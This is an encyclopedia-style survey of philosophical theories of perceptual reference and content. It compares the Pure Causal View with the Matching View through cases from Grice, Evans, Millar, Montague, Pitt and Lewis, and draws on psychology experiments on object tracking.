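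Papineau makes a weaker claim. He takes teleosemantics to be a theory of what thoughts are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter if a merely possible being could have thoughts of another kind. Schulte objects that a theory can't reduce content to selection if content could exist without selection.

Other theorists give up the historical account of functions. Bence Nanay holds, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Swampman's eyes would then have functions from the start. Critics have attacked this account. Garson argues that no theory of functions is free of history, but Conley (2025) disputes this in *Functions and History*.

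Shea's account suggests a compromise, because it allows functions to come from learning and from past contributions to an individual's survival. Swampman would begin without content, but he could start to represent chairs and food once his responses to them had helped keep him alive, even if his brain still worked exactly as it had at first.

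## The Pure Causal View of perceiving an object

When Swampman walks round a chair, it is hard to believe that he doesn't see it. His perceptions have no history behind them, but the chair is causing his experience, and perhaps that is enough. The *Pure Causal View* turns this thought into a general rule:

**A perception is of an object if and only if that object caused it.**

On this view, phenomenal character affects only how accurate a perception is. When the woman looks over the gate at a cow in the dark and seems to see a horse, she perceives the cow, but inaccurately. If the cow had looked like a boulder or a parked van, her perception would have been less accurate, but she would still have been perceiving the cow.

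The rule covers only perceptions, not general concepts such as HORSE.

### Who holds it

The name "Pure Causal View" comes from the philosopher David Pitt, who rejects the view. As he states it, the view covers properties as well as objects, so an experience represents brownness if and only if something's brownness caused it. Few if any philosophers seem to defend the view without qualification, but some come close.

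In *The Causal Theory of Perception*, Grice (1961) begins with H. H. Price's formula that a person perceives a thing if it causes one of their sense impressions. Grice thinks the formula needs a restriction on *how* the thing causes the impression. But he sees no need to limit how wrong the impression can be, because people can see objects through distorting spectacles or rough, thick glass even when they can't recognise them.

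*Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* attributes a related view to Tyler Burge. On this view, a perception is of the object that causes it, that object's state determines whether the perception is accurate, and consciousness plays no part in either. The evidence includes blindsight, in which people with a certain kind of brain damage report no experience of part of their visual field. When asked to guess, they still do much better than chance at saying, for example, which way a line there slants. Burge's view differs from the Pure Causal View because he holds that the perception already represents certain properties, and that the cause determines which object must have them for the perception to be accurate.

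### Photographs and mistaken perceptions

The best argument for the view compares perceptions with photographs. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, explains how Gareth Evans described a photograph of a red ball on a yellow block. Evans wrote its content as a formula:

**Red(x) & Ball(x) & Yellow(y) & Square(y) & On Top Of(x, y)**

The letters x and y don't name any particular ball or block, so a photograph of a different red ball on a different yellow block could have the same content. The first photograph is of *this* ball because this ball was in front of the camera. It is also the ball we have to check to find out whether the camera worked properly. If it was orange, the photograph shows the wrong colour, even if there was a red ball in the next room.

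Grush compares the camera to a witness who leaves out the names and reports only that X handed the loot to Y. The report may fit many handovers, but to judge whether the witness is reliable, we have to check the report against the handover that happened in front of him.

The same reasoning applies to the woman at the gate. Her experience might fit a horse in the next field much better than it fits the cow. If fit determined what she was perceiving, she would be perceiving the horse correctly. But her mistake is about the cow, because the cow is what is affecting her eyes.

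Evans used photographs to describe a theory he rejected, which he called the Photograph Model. According to that theory, a causal link is enough to settle which object a *thought* is about. Evans agreed that thoughts based on perception need such a link but denied that it was enough.

People can see an object while being almost completely wrong about it. Millar (2022), in *Perceiving properties versus perceiving objects*, describes an observer who sees a ship so far away that it looks like a dark speck against a blue expanse. In another of his examples, mirrors and unusual lighting make a large white cube behind someone look like a small blue sphere in front of them, but they still see the cube. Without a causal connection, however, even an experience that exactly resembles an object is not a perception of it, as Strawson's case of Louis and the moose showed.

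Millar does add a small requirement about phenomenal character. The object must produce some distinct element in the experience that sets it apart from its surroundings. A case in *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* shows why. A perfectly camouflaged moth sits on the bark of a tree and causes a bark-like impression, so Price's formula implies that anyone looking at that part of the tree sees the moth. But in an ordinary sense they don't. If they noticed the moth's outline and took it for a loose flake of bark, they would see the moth but be mistaken about what it is.

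Siegel (2006) argues in *How does visual phenomenology constrain object-seeing?* that some causal theories leave out constraints of this kind. The requirement is controversial, and *Perceptual occlusion and the differentiation condition* proposes abandoning it. A defender of the Pure Causal View might say that the visual system has to separate the object from its background, whether or not the result is conscious. That would keep phenomenal character out of the rule, but the rule would no longer mention only causes.

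### Why almost everyone accepts a causal condition

Grice supports the causal condition with two cases. In the first, it looks to a man as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one, directly in front of his eyes. But an expert is producing the impression by stimulating the man's cortex, and the impression stays the same when somebody moves the clock or takes it away. Grice thinks we would deny that the man sees the clock, because the clock plays no part in producing his impression.

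In the second case, a person seems to see a pillar at a certain distance, and a pillar of just that sort stands there. But an unnoticed mirror blocks it from view and reflects a similar pillar from somewhere else. The person sees the reflected pillar, not the one behind the mirror. Yet the experience matches both pillars equally well except in location, where it matches the unseen pillar better. The natural explanation for our verdict is that only the reflected pillar caused the experience.

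Many philosophers conclude that a causal condition is part of the concept of perception. Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2017) note in *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception* that an influential argument for this conclusion rests on intuitions about cases like Grice's. The weaker claim, that nobody in fact sees an object that has no effect on them, needs less support from intuition.

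### Why a cause alone is not enough

Causation may be necessary for perception, but the Stopping Problem shows that it can't be sufficient. When a woman looks at a cow in daylight, the sun and her eyes are among the causes of her visual experience, but she doesn't see her own eyes.

Price suggested separating *standing* conditions from *differential* ones. The states of the sun and the woman's eyes are standing conditions, because dimming the sun or damaging her eyes would change all her visual impressions. The cow's state is a differential condition, because painting the cow would change only some of them. On this proposal, people perceive only the objects involved in differential conditions.

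Grice replies with the example of a dark night on which several torches each light up a different object. Tampering with one torch changes only how its object looks, so the state of each torch is a differential condition. But if the torches are hidden, nobody sees them. The retina raises the same problem for the proposal, because damage to one small patch of it would change only how the part of the scene whose light falls there looks.

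*Deviant causal chains*, in which the right object causes the experience by the wrong route, are also a problem for the pure causal view. Suppose we change Grice's clock case so that the expert notices the clock on the shelf, and this gives him the idea of making the man seem to see a clock. The clock is then among the causes of the man's experience, and the experience matches it perfectly, yet it seems that he still doesn't see the clock. Requiring the experience to be accurate wouldn't help, since it already is.

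One could require the man's experience to depend systematically on the clock, changing whenever the clock did. This would exclude the case in which an expert sets up the experience and then ignores the clock. If the expert kept adjusting the stimulation as the hands moved, it would be less obvious that the man couldn't see the clock, since the setup would start to resemble an artificial eye. But systematic dependence doesn't solve the Stopping Problem, because the woman's experience depends at least as systematically on the light reaching her eyes as on the cow.

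Grice's own solution is to specify the right kind of causation by example. An object counts as perceived if it contributes to an impression in the way that a person's hand does when they look at it in good light. Ordinary people needn't know the details of how this happens, which specialists can fill in. If we found a creature with strange sense organs, we might well ask a specialist how those organs compared with human eyes before deciding whether it could see.

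This handles the retina and the hidden torch fairly well. A hand contributes to the impression by reflecting light to the eyes, whereas a retina receives the light and a torch supplies it. But people can also see a torch that shines straight at them, so the examples must include things that give off light. We then need to explain why the torch counts as the object seen in that case but not when it is hidden and lighting the hand. Grice can rely on our agreement about such cases because he is explaining an ordinary notion. A naturalistic theory of content has to explain what makes the hand's role the right one without assuming that the person sees the hand, so it can't rely on that agreement.

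In *Causality and Perception*, McGinn asks whether the cause is the clock itself or only its surface. If it is only the surface, the Pure Causal View, taken strictly, might imply that nobody sees clocks. We could reply that objects often act through their parts, as a hammer drives in a nail with its head. The view would then need a rule for moving from the part that acts to the whole object, as well as one for ignoring the light and the retina.

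### Locating and tracking the object

Evans and Dretske suggested that a causal link should also enable the perceiver to locate or track the object. Dretske's version doesn't require the perceptual state to be conscious. According to Grush, Evans's version concerns thoughts such as "that beetle is noisy". Evans held that a person can have such a thought only if they can distinguish the beetle from everything else, which they can usually do by locating it.

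This condition on perception excludes many unwanted causes. Seeing the cow enables the woman to point at it, walk up to it, and keep facing it as it moves, but it doesn't help her find the cow's parents. She can't locate the light that produced her experience either, because her eyes have already absorbed it. She knows where her retinas are, but not from seeing the cow, because she would know this even with her eyes shut.

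The retina is harder to exclude if tracking means only that her movements follow changes in a thing. When the cow walks off, her eyes turn to keep its image near the centre of each retina, so in a sense they track the image. One could reply that reaching out or walking forward brings her to the cow. This reply seems right, but it relies on what the state is useful for, as Millikan's account of the frog's signal does.

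Mirrors are another problem for the requirement that perception show an object's correct location. Someone who walked towards where Grice's pillar appears to be would not reach the pillar they were seeing. John Campbell raised a similar objection to Evans, using a tomato reflected in a mirror and an identical tomato hidden behind the mirror. Under the requirement, the viewer could not be thinking about the reflected tomato, but the hidden one has no effect on them.

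Grush replies that Evans required only a practical ability to find the object. A person can home in on a beetle eating inside a beam without knowing at first exactly where it is. Someone wearing prism spectacles that shift or invert the scene can still find an object by keeping an eye on it and moving around. Similarly, a person who moved about in front of the mirror would soon discover it. Even so, Grush regards someone who hasn't noticed the mirror as a borderline case of thinking of the reflected tomato.

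The requirement may be reasonable for thought, but it seems too strong for seeing. If the viewer has to look through a fixed peephole and has no chance to discover the mirror, she surely still sees the reflected pillar. Evans's example of a footballer on television is less clear. The viewer has no ordinary perceptual means of locating the player, so Evans held that the viewer could think of him only through a description, such as "the person causing these pictures". This doesn't settle whether the viewer *sees* the player, and Kendall Walton holds that people see absent things in photographs.

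Relaxing the condition to allow for mirrors also makes it harder to exclude the torches. If the viewer can trace the light back from the mirror to the pillar, it is unclear why she shouldn't trace it further, to the torch lighting the pillar. A possible answer is that a mirror preserves the pattern of the light that falls on it, whereas the pillar's rough surface scatters the light. Her experience therefore contains a good deal of information about the pillar's shape and very little about the torch's. This is a reason to stop at the pillar, but it depends on how much information her experience contains about each object, not on her ability to find the object.

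### Objects and their properties

The best version of the view so far is that a perception is of whatever caused it in the right way. Millar accepts roughly this for objects but argues that it fails for their properties.

Millar's argument depends on what he calls the *insight principle*. If a person can form beliefs, their experience presents a property if and only if it gives them some insight into what that property is like. The insight must come directly from the experience, not from later inference. For squareness, Millar sets a very low minimum. The experience must at least dispose the person to believe that the thing has several sides, has corners, or isn't round.

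Suppose that odd viewing conditions make a square tile look circular. The tile's shape causes the experience by the normal visual route, but the viewer gets none of these beliefs from the experience. Millar concludes that she sees the tile but not its squareness.

In the converse case, Marie lives where there are no squares. She often sees circular objects that look square to her because of complex viewing conditions she knows nothing about. When she looks at one, she comes to believe it has four equal sides. According to Millar, her experience presents squareness even though no square has ever affected her.

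Some philosophers would reject the first verdict. Mark Kalderon holds that when a blue bead looks black in pink light, the viewer still sees its blue. Fiona Macpherson and Clare Batty imagine someone whose colour vision is slightly off, so that a dark blue car looks light blue. They say she still perceives the car's colour, though inaccurately, because she can tell which of two cars is darker. Millar replies that she perceives a relation between the colours without perceiving the exact shade of either, just as a balance can show which of two things is heavier without showing what either weighs.

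A causal theorist could also reject the insight principle. Millar's best defence of it is an example in which every surface that reflects visible light has a certain atomic structure, and nothing else does. Human visual experiences would then depend systematically on that structure, but nobody would say that people see it. The theorist could answer that this isn't the right sort of dependence, but would then have to explain what the right sort is.

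The case of Marie is less decisive. She may have learned about sides, corners and equal lengths from triangles and other shapes. If so, a causal theorist can say that her experience represents squareness by combining simpler properties she has encountered. To rule this out, Millar would need someone with no suitable history, such as a brain in a vat, and it is much less obvious what such a brain's experiences present.

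Millar doesn't conclude that phenomenal character fixes which properties an experience presents. He imagines Paul, a blind man whose glasses contain a camera that converts shapes into patterns of sound. At first, Paul can't learn anything about shape from the pattern for a square. After years of practice, hearing the same pattern leads him directly to believe a square is in front of him. Some people who gain sight after long blindness also can't tell at first whether what they see is round or has corners.

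Millar therefore compares an experience to the thought "that is square". "That" picks out whatever object stands in the right causal relation to the thinker, while "square" picks out whatever meets a condition the thinker understands, such as having four equal sides. This explains why causes matter more for objects than for properties. But the condition has content too, and Millar largely leaves it to empirical research to explain how people come to associate conditions with their experiences.

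### Whether the Disjunction Problem arises

Pitt claims that perceptual states don't face the Disjunction Problem. This is correct if we are asking which object someone perceives, because only things that affected the perceiver on that occasion are candidates, as we saw with the cow in the dark.

But his formulation of the Pure Causal View also covers properties, for which the same reasoning leads to an unacceptable result. Millar's example is a white cube that looks like a blue sphere.

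1. The cube's whiteness and its cubical shape cause the experience.
2. So, by the Pure Causal View, the experience represents something white and cubical.
3. The object is white and cubical.
4. So the experience is accurate, and there is no illusion.

The view was supposed to allow phenomenal character to make a perception inaccurate. Phenomenal character can do that here only if looking blue and round counts as representing something as blue and round. Nothing blue or round caused this experience, so the experience must get that content from something other than its cause.

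A causal theorist might say that an experience represents the properties that *usually* cause experiences of its type. This allows for error, but it brings back the Disjunction Problem. Spheres in ordinary conditions and cubes among carefully placed mirrors both cause experiences of something looking round, so the theorist has to explain why these experiences don't represent *sphere, or cube among mirrors*. Counting only the most common cause doesn't help with Marie, since circles cause all her experiences of things looking square.

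Evans's formula for the photograph has the same gap. The ball and block in front of the camera supply the values of x and y, but the formula also contains "Red" and "Ball", and the cause of this one photograph doesn't explain how it comes to show something red or round. We can explain that by appealing to people who look at the photograph and recognise colours and shapes. But nobody looks at a perception in this way, so a theory of perceptual content also has to explain how a perception represents something as red or round.

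## The Matching View and its limit on error

Suppose a perception represents its object as red or round, however it does so. These properties could then help determine which object the perception is of. When the woman at the gate looks at a cow in the dark, her experience presents something large, dark and four-legged a few metres away, and the cow has all of these properties even though it isn't a horse. According to the *Matching View*, she perceives the cow only if her experience gets some of its properties right in this way.

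### Montague's condition

Michelle Montague defends the view in *The Given* (2016). She accepts that people perceive only objects that are among the causes of their experience, and adds a second requirement:

**A person perceives an object only if the object causes their experience and the experience represents enough of the object's properties correctly.**

Montague's example is a garden shed that looks like a pink elephant to someone with a disorder of the visual system. Light from the shed reaches this person's eyes and causes the experience. According to the Pure Causal View, the person does see the shed, but very inaccurately. She holds that the person doesn't see the shed at all.

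Montague uses the word "content" more widely than most philosophers do. Reiland (2018) notes in *Review of Michelle Montague's The Given* that Montague counts everything a person experiences as part of the experience's content, and that she thinks people experience their own experiences as well as chairs and sheds. But her matching condition depends only on the properties that an experience attributes to an object, which are also part of the experience's content on the usual definition.

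### Which of its causes an experience fits

David Pitt argues that the Matching View solves the Stopping Problem for perception. Suppose a man looks at an elephant in daylight. His experience presents something huge, grey and wrinkled, with a trunk, about ten metres away. The elephant has these properties, but the light travelling from it to his eyes has no wrinkles or trunk, and neither do the cells that fire in his retina and visual cortex. So the experience is of the elephant and not of these other causes. This solution doesn't depend on facts about evolution or on whether the man could find or follow the elephant.

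It works well for light and nerve cells, and fairly well for the pattern on the retina. That pattern has roughly the outline of an elephant, but it is upside down, a few millimetres wide and inside the man's eye.

The elephant's mother is a harder case. Pitt says that the experience doesn't resemble any of the unwanted causes, but it does resemble her, since she is also huge, grey and wrinkled and has a trunk. If she is in another country, the experience is wrong about where she is. But the theorist can't strictly require the correct location, because people can see an object in a mirror while being wrong about where it is.

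Even if the Matching View said that the experience is of whichever cause it fits *best*, it would still need an account of the right kind of causation to exclude causes further out than the object. Suppose a curved mirror makes the elephant's trunk look short and its ears look ragged, and its mother really has a short trunk and ragged ears. Apart from location, the mother might then fit the experience better than the elephant does, but nobody would say that the man was seeing her. The obvious reason is that the light came from the elephant and not from its mother, which is a fact about the causal route.

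### The argument from usefulness

Pitt also argues that there must be some limit on error. Perceivers can't inspect the causal chains behind their experiences, so they have to rely on how things appear. If the role of perception is to inform people about the things around them, an experience that was wrong about its cause in every respect would be more or less useless. Pitt concludes that it wouldn't be a genuine perception of that cause. He adds that nobody would take a completely blank image for a photograph of an elephant. A defender of the Pure Causal View can reply that if light from an elephant produced the image, it is still a photograph of the elephant, though a very bad one.

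The argument supports a weaker limit than Montague seems to want. If an elephant in the road looks like a pink Cadillac, a driver who brakes for what looks like a car will still avoid hitting the elephant. The experience is wrong about the object's colour, shape and kind, but it is still useful. So the argument excludes, at most, experiences that are wrong about nearly everything.

An experience also probably remains a perception when it fails to inform. A hopelessly misleading perception might have the role of informing someone about an elephant but fail to perform it, just as the damaged pineal gland fails to perform its role.

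A state can also be useful but inaccurate. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an example of Tyler Burge's in which an animal's predator detector goes off too often. If the false alarms make the animal stronger and more agile, they may improve its chances of survival, but they are still errors. If usefulness doesn't guarantee accuracy, it isn't obvious why a state must be useful to count as a perception.

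### Matching a whole scene

In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) uses matching to explain what it is to see. He starts with the rule that someone sees if and only if the scene before their eyes causes a matching visual experience. An experience matches a scene to the extent that its informational content is correct, so nothing in the brain or soul has to be like a scale model of the scene. The content of an experience is roughly that of the beliefs it tends to produce. Lewis counts only beliefs that the experience would produce in almost anyone, because Sherlock Holmes would learn more than Dr Watson from the same look at a room. These are partly beliefs about oneself. For example, a person looking out at a storm comes to believe that they are facing a stormy part of the world.

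Lewis then shows that the rule is too broad. In his example, a blind man has electrodes in his brain that, when switched on, give him an experience of a certain landscape. A light meter on his head switches them on whenever the scene in front of him is bright enough. By chance, he is facing a landscape like that, and it is bright enough to trigger them. The scene causes an experience that matches it, but he doesn't see the landscape.

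As in Grice's clock case, the man's experience doesn't depend systematically on the scene, since any equally bright scene would have given him the same experience. Lewis therefore requires that different scenes would have produced different, matching experiences. This dependence needn't involve the usual biological process, since a camera connected to the brain could also let someone see. It needn't last either. If the camera has a loose wire, its owner sees whenever the wire touches its contact.

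Le Catt, in *Censored Vision*, rejects the requirement using an example from Lewis. A censor wants someone to have one particular experience whatever the scene is like. The actual scene happens to produce that experience in the ordinary way, so the censor does nothing, but if the scene had been any different, the censor would have produced the same experience by other means. Lewis says this person is hallucinating. Le Catt thinks they clearly see, even though their experience doesn't depend on the scene in the way Lewis requires. Le Catt's verdict seems right, because a censor who does nothing plays no part in producing the experience. But this doesn't affect the light meter case, where the process that actually operates is sensitive only to brightness.

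Lewis's theory gives Montague only limited support. Lewis discusses seeing in general and sets aside what it takes to see a particular thing. He allows the match to be imperfect, and he claims that his conditions are sufficient for seeing, not that they are necessary. He leaves open, for example, whether someone could see if their experiences were systematically wrong in a way they knew how to correct for.

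### Standing out from the background

Siegel thinks that counterfactual conditions like Lewis's, as well as causal theories, leave out constraints that come from phenomenal character. One such constraint is that the object must stand out from its surroundings, which the camouflaged moth did not do. This is different from getting the object's properties right, as two encounters with camouflaged cuttlefish show.

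*Perceptual occlusion and the differentiation condition* describes two encounters with cuttlefish. In one, a swimmer watched a cuttlefish settle on a large rock and take on the rock's colours, so that he could no longer pick it out. In the other, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith was looking for a cuttlefish in a channel and mistook it for a small rock. Many people would say that Godfrey-Smith saw the cuttlefish he was looking for, but that the swimmer didn't see his while it was on the rock.

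Counting correct properties doesn't explain the difference. The swimmer's experience correctly presented something greyish and greenish where the cuttlefish was. He also had no false belief about what he was looking at, since he knew the cuttlefish was somewhere on the rock. Godfrey-Smith was wrong about what kind of thing he was looking at, but his experience presented the cuttlefish as a separate object.

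Dretske later rejected the requirement. In 1969 he denied that people can see a sheet of white paper on a matching white wall, but by 2007 he thought they could. He argued that they see something where the paper is, and that it can't be the wall, because the paper is in the way. Either way, the example doesn't support a limit on error, because the experience correctly presents the paper as white.

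### How many properties are enough

Montague requires an experience to get enough properties right, but properties are hard to count. An experience of something as round also seems to present it as curved, without corners and not square. When the elephant in the road looks to the driver like a pink Cadillac, the experience is wrong about its colour, shape, shininess and wheels. It is right that there is a single solid thing, larger than a person, standing on the ground and blocking the road. Whether the experience is mostly right depends on how we list the properties.

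So a defender of the view has to say which properties matter most. Alan Millar (not the Millar who proposed the insight principle) requires what a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls a "largely matching experience". Burge suggests a much lower limit. He thinks that to refer to a physical body, the visual system must get some very general fact about its shape right, such as that it has a boundary or holds together. Spatial properties are a natural choice because seeing a material object typically presents some of them to us, as *Object Seeing and Spatial Perception* points out.

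We can test these proposals on the white cube that looked like a small blue sphere. The experience is wrong about the cube's colour, size, shape and location, so it hardly counts as largely matching. It meets Burge's condition, because both cubes and spheres are bounded and hold together. If the viewer sees the cube, as seems plausible, seeing an object must require little matching. But a requirement that weak also admits the Cadillac and Montague's shed. A shed and an elephant are both single bounded things, and the person looking at the shed might also be right about its location.

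It does sound odd to say that someone sees a shed when all they experience is a pink elephant. But this may have more to do with how the experience depends on the shed than with how many properties it gets right. Here are two ways to fill in Montague's example:

- The sight of any shed triggers the same stored image of an elephant. If someone painted the shed or took off its door, nothing in the experience would change.
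- The disorder distorts colours and shapes, but the apparent elephant grows as the person approaches, goes dark on one side when a shadow falls there, and changes shape when the door opens.

Both experiences could be equally wrong at a given moment. In the first version, the person seems to be hallucinating, as the man with the light meter was. In the second, it is more natural to say that they see the shed, but with a very bad visual system. So someone can presumably see an elephant even if it looks to them like a pink Cadillac, provided that the apparent car responds closely enough to what the elephant does.

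A defender might answer that this kind of dependence brings correct representation with it. If the apparent elephant grows as the person approaches the shed, the experience correctly represents something as getting nearer. This is a good reply, but it changes the view. The view would then mostly require the experience to be correct about changes in the object and relations between its parts, not about its colour, shape and kind.

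### Whether a vague limit matters

Pitt thinks the limit on error is probably vague. That isn't a problem in itself. On any theory of seeing, there may be no exact moment when someone on the shore begins to see a ship slowly emerging from fog.

The Matching View runs into difficulty beyond this limit. Suppose a man watches an elephant through an adjustable lens that makes it look more and more like a Cadillac. On the Matching View, he at first sees the elephant less and less accurately. After some vague point he no longer sees it, and he sees nothing else either, because no other cause of his experience matches it any better. His experience then no longer counts as a misperception of the elephant, even though it matches the elephant less than ever.

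Montague could accept this and call the man's state a hallucination. But the man may have kept his eyes on the elephant throughout and still be able to point at it. If he now thinks "that thing is pink", his thought seems false because the elephant is grey. To explain why, we need his thought, and presumably the experience behind it, to be about the elephant.

### Experiments on tracking objects

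In *Perceptual Attribution and Perceptual Reference*, Quilty-Dunn and Green review many psychology experiments on how people keep track of an object while its features change. They give the example of a chameleon that changes from bright chartreuse to dull green while a viewer continues to see it as one animal. The viewer's visual system *refers* to the chameleon and *attributes* colours to it. Psychologists think it does both with temporary representations called object files, each of which picks out one object and stores some of its features.

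In a common experiment, people see about eight items on a screen, and some of them, perhaps four, flash to mark them as targets. The items then move about, and people try to follow the targets. They can usually follow about four, or more if the items move slowly.

Zhou and colleagues had people track items whose features changed unpredictably. Turning a circle into a square, or a square into a long rectangle, didn't disrupt tracking, but punching a hole in a circle did, and so did turning a 5 into a 9, which creates a closed loop. So changing whether a shape contains a hole can disrupt tracking more than a large change in its outline.

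However, if a circle becomes a square and the visual system registers the change, the new representation is accurate, so there is no error. Missed changes are more relevant to the Matching View. Bahrami briefly covered the items with splashes while their colour or shape changed. People noticed more changes in the items they were tracking than in the others, but they still missed a significant proportion of the changes in items they tracked successfully. They kept track of these items even though their visual systems must have either kept the old feature, which was now wrong, or stopped representing that feature.

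The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn took results like these to support a theory close to the Pure Causal View. He held that a brute causal mechanism connects the visual system to an object. Some of the object's properties trigger this mechanism, but the visual system can refer to the object without attributing those properties to it.

Other experiments suggest that attributed properties do sometimes help, at least in keeping track of an object. Hollingworth and colleagues asked people to look at the centre of a ring of coloured discs and then move their eyes to one of them. People take in almost nothing during an eye movement, so the experimenters could turn the ring slightly without anyone noticing. The eyes then landed halfway between the target and its neighbour, so people could not tell the two apart by location. On 98% of these trials, their first corrective eye movement still went to the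 target, which they could have identified only by its colour.

A third method uses reaction times. A letter or other feature appears briefly on one object, and then the objects move to new positions. People respond faster if the feature reappears on the same object. In a study by Moore and colleagues, this advantage disappeared when the objects suddenly changed colour in full view, whereas Jiang found that it shrank. But when the colour changed while the object was behind a screen, the advantage was 57 milliseconds, not significantly different from the 55 milliseconds when the colour stayed the same. The visual system seems to treat a sudden visible change of colour as evidence that the old object has gone, and to ignore a change that happens out of sight.

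Papenmeier and colleagues found a similar pattern in tracking. Swapping colours between targets and other items didn't harm tracking when the items moved smoothly. When the whole display suddenly rotated or zoomed, or the items jumped, people tracked the targets better if each had its own colour and kept it.

Quilty-Dunn and Green conclude that the visual system relies on different features in different contexts. This makes it hard to defend a limit set as a number or a fixed list of properties. They also point out that an attributed property can help secure reference even if the object doesn't have it. A visual system might track a disc by its apparent colour and succeed even if it has the colour wrong, as long as the disc keeps looking the same. In that case the attributed property matters to reference, which the Pure Causal View denies, but the attribution doesn't have to be correct.

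The experiments don't rule out a very low limit such as Burge's. The items people tracked were visible, bounded objects most of the time, and people were usually right about roughly where the items were. Nobody tested an experience that was wrong about its object in every respect.

Most of these results also concern how the visual system *maintains* reference to an object. Quilty-Dunn and Green distinguish this from *locking*, in which the system first comes to refer to the object. A defender of the Matching View could require a reasonable match only during locking. The man with the lens would then continue to see the elephant, because he saw it properly before the distortion began, while someone who first looked when the lens was fully turned would see nothing. This fits the tracking results better than Montague's condition does, but it seems arbitrary that only one of them would see the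 elephant when both have the same experience and are looking at it through the same lens.

### Two identical elephants

The Brains Blog's *Perceptual Content* (2018) says a theory of perception should explain both what makes a perception the perception of a particular thing and how perceptions of different but exactly similar things could have the same phenomenal character. If such perceptions can have the same phenomenal character, that character alone can't determine which of the things someone perceives.

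Suppose a zoo has two elephants, Ada and Bess, that look exactly alike. A visitor sees Ada on Monday and Bess in the same place on Tuesday. Each experience fits both elephants equally well in size, colour and shape. Location distinguishes them on Monday, when only Ada is in front of the visitor, but it can also favour the wrong elephant. If a mirror hid Bess and reflected Ada, as with Grice's two pillars, Bess would fit the experience better, because she would be where the elephant appeared to be. If matching were all that mattered, the visitor would then be seeing Bess rather than Ada.

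Montague avoids this result by requiring the object to cause the experience. But then causation makes the experience about Ada, and the matching condition only requires the experience to be accurate enough about her.

Montague tries to explain why perception seems to put people in touch with particular things, and not just with colours and shapes. She holds that perceiving an object involves a thought of the form "that thing, F", and that this thought itself adds something to the experience. But the visitor's thought "that thing, grey" would seem the same whether it was about Ada or Bess. So the thought could explain why the experience seems to be of *some* particular thing, but not why it is of Ada.

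Reiland sees no good reason to bring such thoughts into perception. The visual system might refer to objects without using concepts, as Burge and Pylyshyn believe, and this would serve the same purpose as Montague's "that thing". The tracking experiments fit this suggestion well. People corrected their eye movements by colour after a shift they hadn't noticed, so they can hardly have worked out in thought which disc was which.

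### What "represents correctly" takes for granted

The matching condition compares the properties an experience attributes to an object with the properties the object has. We can apply it only if we already know which properties the experience attributes. For the elephant, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The elephant causes the experience.
2. The experience presents something as huge, grey and wrinkled, with a trunk.
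3. The elephant is huge, grey and wrinkled, and has a trunk.
4. So the experience is accurate enough to be a perception of the elephant.

Step 2 already mentions content. If the experience presents something as grey because grey things cause experiences of that type, both original problems return, since white things in shadow and light of a certain composition can also cause such experiences. We can't exclude the light by saying that it isn't grey and so doesn't match the experience, because that assumes the experience presents something as grey, and we were trying to explain why it does.

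This is circular only if matching is meant to explain all perceptual content. If something else explains which properties an experience attributes, matching can help select the object without circularity. But the Matching View then needs a solution to both the Disjunction and Stopping Problems for properties in order to solve the Stopping Problem for objects.

Lewis derives the properties from the beliefs that an experience tends to produce. This is reasonable in a theory of seeing, but a theory of content still has to explain why the belief is about grey things. The Disjunction Problem arises for beliefs too. Burge would appeal to causal relations and perceptual constancy, but these also leave more than one candidate property.

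Montague's explanation relies on phenomenal character. Someone who sees a red chair is aware of a red quality in their own experience, and this quality exactly resembles the redness they attribute to the chair. Ott (2016) complains in *Phenomenal Intentionality and the Problem of Representation* that philosophers who think phenomenal character fixes content have little to say about how it does so. Montague at least offers an answer, but it relies on resemblance, so it needs an account of how a quality of an experience can be like a quality of a chair.

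Montague says that the experience must *represent* enough of the object's properties *correctly*, whereas Pitt says that it must *resemble* the object. Montague's wording is easier to understand, but it takes content for granted. Pitt's avoids this circle if resemblance doesn't depend on what a state is about. However, an experience isn't large or wrinkled, and Lewis denied that what goes on in a perceiver is much like what goes on before their eyes.

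Paul, the blind man with the camera in his glasses, could also meet Montague's condition but fail Pitt's. Once he has learned to recognise squares by ear, his experience seems to represent them correctly, but it is hard to see how a pattern of sound resembles a square.

### A perception of an elephant and a perception as of one

Pitt doesn't think we have to choose between the intuitions behind the Pure Causal View and the Matching View. He suggests that "a perception of an elephant" has two meanings. It can mean a perception that an elephant caused, or it can mean one that resembles an elephant, which philosophers often call a perception *as of* an elephant. Neither implies the other:

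| Case | Did an elephant cause the experience? | Is the experience as of an elephant? |
|---|---|---|
| An elephant in good light | Yes | Yes |
| An elephant that looks like a pink Cadillac | Yes | No |
| A garden shed that looks like a pink elephant | No | Yes |
| A hallucination of an elephant in an empty room | No | Yes |

Under the first meaning, we can ask *which* elephant someone perceives, but the second need not concern any specific elephant, just as a painting can show an elephant without being a portrait of a particular one.

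The distinction explains why both sides can seem right about the elephant that looks like a Cadillac, but it doesn't settle their disagreement. Everyone can accept that the experience isn't *as of* an elephant. Montague would also say that someone who has such an experience doesn't perceive the elephant, while defenders of the Pure Causal View would say that the person does.

Pitt thinks the second meaning is arguably better if we are interested in the content of the experience itself, since the perceiver has access only to how things appear. But a theory of misperception needs both meanings, because the error consists in presenting *that elephant* as a pink car. As with Evans's photograph, the cause supplies only the object, and something else has to supply the properties.

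The second meaning also doesn't give a perception a single content. An experience that resembles an elephant resembles a good plaster model just as closely, and on a dark night an experience that resembles a horse may resemble a cow too. If resemblance decides what an experience is *as of*, the first experience is as of an elephant or a plaster model, which is the Disjunction Problem again. One could avoid this by saying that the experience presents only the colour, shape and size that the elephant and the model share, but then something other than resemblance has to explain why the man who has it thinks of an elephant and not of a model.

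## What it means for a mental state to resemble something

Neither an experience of an elephant nor the brain of the person having it has a trunk, so if the experience is *as of* an elephant because it resembles one, the resemblance must be less obvious. One possibility is *phenomenal resemblance*, in which the experience and the elephant share a quality, so that the greyness in the experience is like the greyness of the elephant. Another is *structural resemblance*, in which they share only a pattern, so that the relations among a set of internal states match the relations among the things those states stand for. Both ideas face old objections.

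### Symmetry, twins and Berkeley

Nelson Goodman, quoted in O'Brien's *How Does Mind Matter?*, gave the best-known objections to explaining representation as resemblance. The Duke of Wellington doesn't represent a painting of him, even though he resembles it as much as it resembles him. Few things represent themselves, though everything resembles itself perfectly. Cars from one assembly line are very alike, but none of them is a picture of the others.

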